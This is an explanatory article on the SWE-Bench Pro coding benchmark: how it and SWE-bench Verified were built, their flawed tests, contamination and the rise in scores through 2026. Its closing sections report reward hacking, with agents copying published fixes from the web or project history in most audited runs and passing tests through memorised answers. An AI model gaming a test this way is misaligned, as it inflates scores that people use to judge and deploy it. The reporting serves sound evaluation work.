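# SWE-Bench Pro: Scale AI's Test of AI Agents on Long Software Engineering Tasks

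## How SWE-bench grades coding agents, and why its Verified set wore out

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark that the data company Scale AI published in September 2025 to test whether AI agents can make large changes to real codebases. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a result. People who track AI progress watch the scores because decisions depend on them. AI companies quote coding scores to promote new models, and their customers use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra describes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) links such measurements to decisions about whether a model is safe to deploy.

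SWE-Bench Pro takes its format from an older test, SWE-bench. Scale AI meant it to replace SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench on which most AI companies were then reporting results.

### How a merged fix becomes a test

Open-source projects on GitHub keep their code in repositories. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. A developer with a fix proposes it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns these issues and pull requests into a benchmark. It presents an issue as the task and grades the solution using the tests that the developer added with the fix.

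The SWE-bench team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying each fix. They discarded candidates if no test went from failing to passing or if the software would not install, which left 2,294 tasks.

1. The evaluator rewinds the repository to its state just before the fix.
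2. The agent receives that repository and the text of the issue. The average issue runs to 195 words, and the average codebase to 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files.
3. The agent edits the code. Its edits, taken together, form a patch.
4. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail before a correct change and pass after it, so they check that the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests must keep passing throughout, and they catch a fix that breaks something else.
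5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit.

An agent's resolve rate, the number shown on leaderboards, is the share of tasks it resolves in a single attempt. Grading does not directly use the developers' own code change, called the reference patch, and an agent's solution may look nothing like it. But much of the later trouble arose because the developers wrote their tests with that one solution in mind, and because in 60% of the tasks a single fail-to-pass test decides whether the issue counts as fixed.

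In 2023, Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. A text search picked out some files and the model wrote its patch from those, without working as an agent. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the reference patch had edited, it resolved only 4.8%. Scores rose once developers put models inside scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, its prompt and its limits on steps or cost. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a recent set-up in which the model gets a command line and a file editor inside a container with no network access. Epoch AI also deletes all of the repository's history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

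### What SWE-bench Verified added

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI wanted to use the test to track how far its models could act on their own. Its staff found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The developers had decided to retire the argument, so the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

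OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task. Each reviewer scored how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution, and OpenAI used the harshest of the three scores. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults. It kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so, and worked with the makers of SWE-bench to release them as SWE-bench Verified.

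GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the old set and 33.2% on the new one. Some of that gain came from a shift towards easier tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

### Too familiar and too easy

Scale AI's researchers had two complaints about this set. The first was contamination, which occurs when a model sees tasks or answers during training that it is later tested on. Most popular open-source projects carry permissive licences such as MIT or Apache, which let anyone reuse the code on light conditions. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) argued that this makes the projects especially likely to be included in the web-scale collections of text and code that companies use to train models.

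When OpenAI launched Verified, it acknowledged the risk that models had seen the tasks in training, and the mix of tasks adds to that risk. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, found that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Copies and discussions of those fixes have had years to spread. Test-makers often put a marker string in their files so that AI companies can filter them out of training data, but ordinary code on GitHub has no such marker.

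The other complaint was that the tasks were too easy. Deng and colleagues found that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines. OpenAI's own reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 39% of the tasks and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Those estimates may be optimistic. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by the evaluation organisation METR in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the tasks estimated at under fifteen minutes. Still, the reference patches are short, averaging about 17 changed lines in a sample that METR (2026) examined, compared with 32.8 for the original SWE-bench.

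The clean-up probably made this worse, because reviewers removed issues with an unclear scope, and issues with a perfectly clear scope tend to be small, isolated bugs. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects unaided. It would be much weaker evidence that they can design a feature or work in an unfamiliar private codebase.

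### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

The fullest evidence against Verified came from OpenAI, the company that had made it, five months after SWE-Bench Pro was released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) begins with the best score, which had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This looked like saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so near a test's ceiling that the test no longer separates them. A ceiling at 80% is odd, though, and it meant that either the models could not do the remaining fifth of the tasks or something was wrong with the tasks.

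OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had defects serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or human to solve.

The most common defect, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that is too narrow, meaning it enforces an implementation detail that isn't in the issue and so fails correct solutions. One example is the task pylint-4551. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a codebase. The issue is a request to make pyreverse read type hints, the notes in which programmers declare that a value is, say, a string. The developers' solution included a new function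 named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. An agent that makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but doesn't create a function with that name will fail, because the test file crashes on the import before it checks anything about type hints.

Another 18.8% had tests that are too wide, meaning that they check for behaviour that the issue does not describe. In sympy-18199, from a library for symbolic mathematics, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves a given remainder a on division by p. The issue points out that when p divides a evenly, x = 0 is a solution and the function misses it. That is a modest fix. However, the developers' pull request closed three issues at once, and among other things it extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The task description contains only the one issue while the tests cover all three.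 In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix that the description asked for and then failed on the other two. (The last 5.1% of the audited problems had assorted faults.)

Three people had reviewed each task in 2024 and missed these problems. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI gave a plausible reason: flaws in a test are much easier to see next to a capable agent's best attempt, and in 2024 there were few such attempts to look at. Brand and Denain had also put the share of bad tasks lower, at 5–10%, after checking 40 of the tasks that five leading systems had all failed.

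The 59.4% applies only to the hardest tasks in Verified. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If every other task were sound, a perfect agent with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, plus whatever it gained from lucky guesses. The leading score of 80.9% was about fourteen tasks short of that. The original SWE-bench team put the ceiling higher, at 87–95% according to Latent Space, so the exact figure is uncertain.

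### Answers from memory

Some models were passing tests that they should have failed. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1, then implemented it. The model most likely learned about the parameter from Django's release notes or later code in its training data.

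To see how far this went, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each Verified task, including the reference patch and the tests, and had it question three other models over up to fifteen turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained beyond what the questions had supplied. For the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and staff read the cases that OpenAI published.

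All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of an issue about Django's login code, produced the exact condition the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to an astronomy library and the comment above it, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, gave details of the issue and the changed lines of the patch. These are hand-picked examples, and OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce.

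In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each Verified issue piece by piece to models that had no access to the code. Human experts looked for correct details in the responses that the prompt had not contained. Every model evaluated recalled such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and actual patch lines or test contents on more than 18%. The second figure is stronger evidence of recall, since a good programmer might guess the right file from a bug report alone.

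They also disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug, without changing what the software does. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, though they ran the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. As a control, they disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and that model scored 17.27% with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise does not in itself make a task harder, but the evidence is one model and 19 solved tasks. The drops may also reflect familiarity with the codebase rather than memorised fixes, since an engineer who knew Django well would also slow down if someone renamed all its parts.

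Defective tests and memorised answers do more damage together than either does alone. An overly narrow test alone lowers all agents' scores about equally, so their ranking stays the same. A memorised answer to a fair task changes little for a strong agent that would have solved the task anyway. But suppose two equally skilled agents attempt the pylint task, and only one has seen the merged code in training. Both write working solutions, but only the one that has seen the name `get_annotation` passes. Strong agents already solve most of the fair tasks, so tasks like this one account for much of the remaining difference between their scores, and a higher score increasingly reflects having seen the answers in training. Mia Glaese, who worked on Verified at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the benchmark had begun to measure how well an agent guesses the name of a function.

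OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The slowdown in Verified scores ended six weeks later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, up from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% in February. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had called defective. Some of those passes may come from better guesses about what a project's developers would have done and some from memory, but both count equally toward the score.

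## How SWE-Bench Pro was built, and what models first scored in 2025

Scale AI wanted longer tasks than Verified had, from code that models were less likely to have seen. Deng and colleagues collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories of consumer apps, business software and developer tools, and divided them into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Anyone can download the tasks and their reference patches.
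- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI publishes neither the tasks nor the scores. It plans to use them to check whether models have become too well adapted to the public set.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes the scores but not the code.

The paper sets a range of 50 to 100 tasks per repository to keep one project from dominating, as Django does in Verified. The commercial set can't meet that range, since it averages about 15 tasks per repository. The public set also includes languages other than Python. A commenter on Hacker News counted 280 tasks in Go, 266 in Python, 165 in JavaScript and 20 in TypeScript.

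### Copyleft licences and private code

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). These let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes software derived from it must release that software on the same terms. AI companies that sell closed models have reason to avoid such code because a court might decide that the terms extend to the model or its output. Deng and colleagues therefore expected companies to leave it out of their training data. In their launch post, Deng and colleagues went further and described the tasks as code that models "haven't been trained on".

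The evidence for that is weak. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) examined the training data of several popular code models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude copyleft code. Selecting code by licence doesn't fully work either. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites a study by Katzy and colleagues that found licence inconsistencies in every dataset it examined, all of which had been built this way. Both findings concern older or openly documented datasets, and the largest AI companies may be more careful. One Hacker News commenter, who claimed to have worked on this at Google, wrote that the company avoids restrictively licensed code as best it can.

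A licence also doesn't hide the fixes, which are in the projects' public histories. The reference patches have been in a public dataset since September 2025. A commenter in the same thread who identified themselves as one of the benchmark's authors called copyleft a "best attempt at decontamination" and said that only the private code offers real decontamination. That seems about right. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of AI code review, used the copyleft approach with three other precautions and still warned that it could not rule out contamination. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks SWE-Bench Pro for tasks that its models may have memorised, which it would not need to do if the licences had kept the code out of training data.

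The private code is a much stronger defence. It came from startups Scale AI had bought, startups its employees had founded, and codebases it purchased from others. But outsiders can't inspect these tasks, so they have to take Scale AI's word that the descriptions are clear and the tests are fair.

### From two commits to a task

Deng and colleagues started from commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, rather than from issues and pull requests. This let them also use changes that nobody had described properly at the time.

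1. They took two consecutive commits where the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature. The changes to test files became the test patch, and all the other changes became the reference patch.
2. Professional engineers built a container for each codebase, a sealed package with all the software that the code needs, so that the tests run the same way on any machine.
3. The team checked, as for SWE-bench, that the reference patch turned failing tests into passing ones. They ran each set of tests three times and removed any test that did not pass consistently.
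4. Writers turned whatever the developers had left behind (commit messages, issues, discussions) into a task description.
5. Reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or had nothing to do with the description. If no tests survived, they dropped the task.

The writers often had little information to work from. One commit's full message was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". From this and the related sources, a writer produced a complete bug report, with steps to reproduce the problem and a list of what the importer should do, including how it should handle properties it doesn't recognise.

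Most descriptions also have two parts that SWE-bench's lack. The requirements list behaviour that the tests check, including the exact wording of an error message if a test depends on it. The interface lists the names and locations of the functions and classes that the tests call. In Verified's pylint task, it would have included `get_annotation`. Scale AI kept vague tasks and filled in the missing details, whereas OpenAI had thrown such tasks out.

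The paper's example comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every book. A part of the site called BookWorm fills in missing book details from Amazon and another database, ISBNdb. The task in the problem statement is to add Google Books as a fallback for when the Amazon lookup fails or only a 13-digit ISBN is available. The statement also includes criteria for success: the code should correctly read details such as the title, authors and page count, handle missing fields, and return nothing if Google finds no match or more than one.

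The interface then names four functions and two classes. `fetch_google_book` takes an ISBN and returns Google's raw data, or nothing if the request fails. `process_google_book` converts that data to Open Library's format, and `stage_from_google_books` fetches a book's details and adds them to a batch for import. The class `BaseLookupWorker` is a general worker that takes items from a queue, and `AmazonLookupWorker` uses it to look up Amazon identifiers in groups of up to ten. Nothing in a request for Google Books suggests reorganising the Amazon code. The project's developers chose to do that, and the agent receives the result along with the file it belongs in. The agent still has a good deal of code to write, but much of the design is already done.

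### How large the tasks are

The average reference patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial edits of up to about ten lines. The typical task is probably smaller than the average, though. They report that "over 100" tasks need more than 100 changed lines. If the real number is close to 100, most tasks are below the average and a minority of very large ones raises it.

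The paper says the tasks may take a professional engineer "hours to days", but it reports no timings of people doing them. It also gives no estimates by reviewers, which OpenAI did provide for Verified. The claim therefore rests on the size of the patches, which is a poor guide to time. A hundred lines of routine code can take less effort than a three-line fix to a bug that nobody understands, and an engineer who was given the Open Library interface would have less to work out than the people who designed it. The tasks are clearly bigger than those in Verified, but how much longer they would take a person is unknown.

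### The first scores, and what the run limits did to them

Deng and colleagues ran the models in SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold with a command line, a file editor and search tools. They had also tried a simpler scaffold, Agentless, but it struggled to edit several files at once. In the September 2025 version of the paper, GPT-5 had the highest score, resolving 23.3% of the public set. Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%, a difference within Scale AI's margins of error of about three points. The older GPT-4o resolved 4.9%. The leading models were scoring over 70% on SWE-Bench Verified, so the drop looked very large, and Scale AI made it the main finding of its launch post.

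Part of the drop came from the way Scale AI ran the test. Two weeks after the launch, Deng and colleagues wrote on the project's web page that the paper's runs had been limited to $2 and 50 turns per task, and that this held the models back. A turn is one step in which the model issues a command and reads the output. The September 2025 version of the paper gives the limit as 200 turns. The team began new runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, and the November 2025 revision leads with those scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 43.6%.

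| Model | Public set, $2 and 50 turns | Public set, no cost limit and 250 turns | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 43.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | – | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | – | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | – | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | – | 3.6% |

("High" is a setting that makes GPT-5 reason for longer. A dash means that the paper and leaderboards give no score.)

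Claude Sonnet 4 is the same model in both columns, but its score more than doubled under the looser limits. It was eight points behind GPT-5 (high) under the tight limits and about a point ahead under the loose ones, though that lead is well within the margin of error of roughly 3.6 points that Deng and colleagues give. An agent that has to find its way around an unfamiliar codebase, edit four files and rerun the tests can easily need more than 50 commands. The cost limit also puts more expensive models at a disadvantage, since $2 buys fewer steps from them. Scores under a fixed budget are useful to someone who has that budget, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can do the work.

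Because Scale AI loosened both limits at once, the results don't show how much each one mattered, and some of the difference may have other causes. GPT-5 (high) scored 36.3% when Deng and colleagues first posted results under the loose limits, and later 41.8% under the same stated limits. They had warned that the early results might change, but this 5.5-point change is larger than the gap between first and fourth place on the later version of that leaderboard, counting only models from the first round. The choice of scaffold seems to have mattered less, at least for Sonnet 4.5, for which Deng and colleagues reported comparable results with mini-swe-agent, an alternative to SWE-agent.

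### Is private code harder?

The commercial set matters most for the contamination question, since models are unlikely to have trained on code that was never public. Its best scores in the November 2025 revision are 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15.7% for GPT-5 (high). Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% on the public set, but the apparent gap of 26 points is between two different models. Deng and colleagues also put the public and private results side by side in a summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, where they write that the best models solve fewer than 45% of the public tasks and fewer than 20% of the private ones.

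But these are different models under different limits. Opus 4.1's 17.8% was already in the September 2025 version, so it comes from the runs limited to $2 and 50 turns, and the score for GPT-5 (high) very likely does too. Under those limits, Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public set and GPT-5 (high) resolved 25.9%, which makes the gaps 4.9 and 10.2 points. With only 276 commercial tasks, Opus 4.1's score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so its gap could be due to chance. The gap for GPT-5 (high) is too large for that, and Sonnet 4's score fell by almost half, from 17.6% to 9.1%. Every model that Scale AI ran on both sets did worse on the private code.

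So there is probably a real gap, but it is much smaller than 26 points. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. Other possible explanations are that the models had seen some of the public code, or that the startups' tasks have worse tests or less common tools. Scores on the held-out set would help separate these explanations, because its tasks are unpublished but come from the same kind of projects as the public ones. Scale AI has kept those scores private.

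### What happens without the extra instructions

One experiment in the paper gave models only the problem statement, without the requirements and the interface. GPT-5 (high) fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%, a drop of about two thirds for each. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim elsewhere that the problem statement alone should be enough to solve a task.

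One explanation is that the tests reject valid solutions. An agent that correctly adds Google Books to Open Library but names its functions differently will fail tests that call `fetch_google_book`. On this view, the lower scores understate the agents' ability, and the extra instructions only make the test fair. Deng and colleagues say they included the interface for this reason, and they list the dependence on the original tests among the benchmark's limitations.

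The other explanation is that the instructions give the agent part of the solution. A large part of an engineer's work is deciding what the software should do in odd cases and how to divide the work between functions. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for that kind of reasoning, argues that SWE-Bench Pro and similar tests assume a perfect specification and so never measure whether an agent could have produced one. Deng and colleagues also concede that their additions may make the tasks too prescriptive.

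In *LHAW*, a later Scale AI paper, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that three models could each solve at least once in three attempts. They deleted one or two details from the task descriptions, ran agents on the altered versions, and selected 100 of those versions. The agents failed every time on 31, had mixed results on 34, and reliably worked out what was missing on 35. When agents could question a simulated user who knew the deleted details, the leading models recovered much of the performance they had lost across SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks, although GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and Gemini models too few.

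This fits the view that the instructions replace conversations a developer would normally have with colleagues, but it doesn't prove it. The same hidden tests still determine which patches pass, and a user who reveals an arbitrary function name helps just as much as one who explains what the feature is for. Engineers could check by reading the patches that failed without the instructions and counting how many actually work, but the paper reports no such check. It also removed the requirements and the interface together, so the results don't show whether agents mainly lacked the names or the described behaviour. Both explanations are probably partly true, so neither 26% nor 8% is a clean measure of how often GPT-5 could handle such a change on its own. Later audits also found defects in the requirements and tests, which makes the scores even harder to interpret.

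### Why the agents failed

To find out why runs failed, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and assign it to one of ten categories. They chose 20 turns because the resulting classifications agreed with human judgements better than those based on 10 or 40. They cite 87% agreement with people as evidence that the method is reliable, but that figure comes from earlier work on SWE-agent. GPT-5 also classified its own failures, as well as those of the other models.

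Claude Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74.0% of its failed runs. The judge attributed 48.5% of those failures to a wrong solution and 32.7% to syntax errors, or code that breaks the language's rules. GPT-5 submitted a patch in only 36.9% of its failed runs, and the judge attributed nearly all the others to mistakes in using tools. Sonnet 4 more often filled up its context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, or got stuck repeating itself.

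The paper's text and table give different percentages for the same failures. Opus 4.1's share of wrong solutions, for example, is 35.9% in the text and 48.5% in the table. Most of these differences arise because the text gives shares of all failed runs, while the table gives separate shares for failed runs that submitted a patch and those that didn't. Opus 4.1 had 330 wrong solutions among 920 failed runs, 681 of which submitted a patch. A single attempt at each public task would have left it with only about 565 failures, so the analysis must include repeated runs or other tasks, but the paper doesn't explain which.

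A bigger problem is that none of the ten categories covers running out of turns or money, so the judge had to file such runs under something else. GPT-5 supposedly failed mostly because it misused its tools, yet its score with high reasoning rose from 25.9% to 41.8% when Scale AI loosened the limits. Sonnet 4's score rose most, and the judge had filed 63.4% of its failed patches under "other". Many of these agents were probably interrupted.

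The same doubt applies to the finding that scores fall as the reference patch covers more lines and files. Larger changes are presumably harder, but they also take more turns, so they are more likely to reach the 50-turn limit. There are also only about 20 to 30 tasks in the groups with the largest patches, those covering ten or more files or over 500 lines. Differences between projects were at least as striking. On some repositories every model scored below 10%, while on others some models scored above 50%.

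## How scores rose to 80% by mid-2026, and how many answers were looked up

OpenAI gave up on Verified in February 2026, partly because of contamination, and asked other companies to report results on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro, as it had been doing for some months. It had also used GPT-5 to question other models about SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It found some contamination, but this was milder and much rarer than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a whole reference patch word for word. OpenAI didn't publish counts. Its method tested only what models remember from training, but an agent with a command line may be able to look up a fix instead.

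Anthropic was also reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, added the test to its public dashboard of AI capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS says it made the switch because leading models were approaching the ceiling of older benchmarks.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

According to OpenAI, the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The table shows some of the steps. The companies reported the 2026 scores themselves. Most appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) or in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards.

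| Date | Model | Public set | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Scale AI |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | Scale AI |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Anthropic |
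| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic |

Most of the first increase probably came from looser run limits rather than better models. From a fairer starting point of about 43%, scores rose about 37 points.

Anthropic's models account for most of the remaining rise. GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 0.9 points, or about seven tasks, which could easily be chance. OpenAI still presented this as "solving more tasks end-to-end in a single pass than previous models". Its own table showed Claude Opus 4.7 almost six points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, but 13 points behind it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

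The biggest jump came from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Scores rose more steadily among the Claude models that anyone could use, from 53.4% to 64.3%, 69.2% and then 80% for Fable 5. All these scores are from the public set, whose fixes are on the web, so they are poor evidence of how well the models handle private code.

### One model, several scores

Each company chooses its own scaffold and settings. Anthropic uses its model's highest reasoning setting and averages the results over five attempts per task. It generally takes rivals' figures from their reports or from public leaderboards. OpenAI runs its models in a research environment that can behave a little differently from the product it sells.

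CAIS instead ran every model in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. The companies had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but CAIS measured 50.5% and 56.7%, reversing their order. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini fell from a reported 54.4% to 38.3%. When CAIS ran the two OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% and GPT-5.4-mini 50.7%, so the scaffold explains much of their lower scores in Terminus-2.

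Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that companies may train their models around the conventions of particular tools. They work at Tessl, which builds this kind of scaffolding, so they have a stake in arguing that it matters, but their main example comes from a public leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own scaffold and 79.8% in another company's. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Pro. Gorinova and colleagues conclude that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems rather than two models.

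### What people concluded from the scores

Scale AI emphasized how low the first scores were in 2025, which could lead readers to conclude that agents were much further from doing professional work than their scores on SWE-bench Verified had suggested.

By spring 2026 people were citing SWE-Bench Pro as evidence of fast progress. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reported the model's 11-point gain near the top. A Substack essay, *How good is Mythos?*, found Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the trend of earlier models on many good benchmarks, and about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, its best result. The essay added that the estimate was uncertain and that the model might have memorised some answers.

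A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used SWE-Bench Pro scores to estimate Mythos Preview's "time horizon", METR's measure of the length of task (timed on people) that a model completes with a given reliability. The commenter judged the gain on SWE-Bench Pro from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to be about as large as the gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On that basis, the commenter guessed that Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people 2.5 to 4 hours with 80% reliability, but warned that memorisation could spoil the estimate.

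Another weakness is that Scale AI's 22.7% score for Opus 4.1 came from runs under tight limits. If the reader used that score, they overestimated the earlier gain, and their guess for Mythos Preview is too low. Memorisation would bias the guess upward. Without timings of people doing these tasks, the test gives no direct way to check the guess.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A project may reject a patch that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens on the older SWE-bench Verified. METR paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers reviewed them much as they would any pull request, without being told who wrote each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how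 much such decisions vary, so METR scaled the agents' results against that figure.

Even with this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not fix the problem. The agents' merge rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it counted only models that had led the field at release.

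METR did not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, but human contributors normally revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the style complaints. Still, figures from live projects are roughly similar to METR's. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 agent-written pull requests in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%.

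One can only guess how far this carries over to SWE-Bench Pro. Its average reference patch is about six times as long as those in METR's sample, which gives a reviewer more to object to. But the newest models METR tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Code quality may have kept improving in later models.

### The companies' notes on memorisation

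OpenAI put an asterisk beside SWE-Bench Pro in its results for GPT-5.5, with a note, quoted by Ganhotra, that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic reported in a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7* that it had screened Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual for memorised answers. The screens flagged some of the problems in these sets. When Anthropic left those problems out, Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6.

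This addresses only whether the new model is better than the old one. If both had memorised the same fixes, leaving those tasks out would lower both scores but hardly change the gap, so 64.3% could still be too high. The footnote gives neither the number of flagged problems nor the scores without them. Ganhotra objects that the companies know enough to qualify their headline numbers but keep publishing them. He wants every leaderboard to report its leakage checks and a second score on the cleaner part of the test.

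### Looking up the answer during the test

In answer retrieval, unlike memorisation, the agent finds the published fix during the test, so filtering training data doesn't prevent it. While setting up its own runs, CAIS found that agents could get the fix from the project's saved history or from the web. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways.

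Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, measured how common this was. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the company built an auditing agent to read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. It found that the agent had copied the merged fix or the corrected file from the web almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and had taken the fix from the project's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the runs that passed. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor.

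Sometimes an agent can tell from the test environment that a bug has already been fixed. In a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for handling data files. The test machine had a version of jq newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and searched for the solution. That would be sensible in ordinary work, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. But a company with a new bug in its own code has no published fix to find, so a score that depends on finding one overstates how useful the agent would be.

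Cursor then reran the models with the history removed and web access blocked, except for downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

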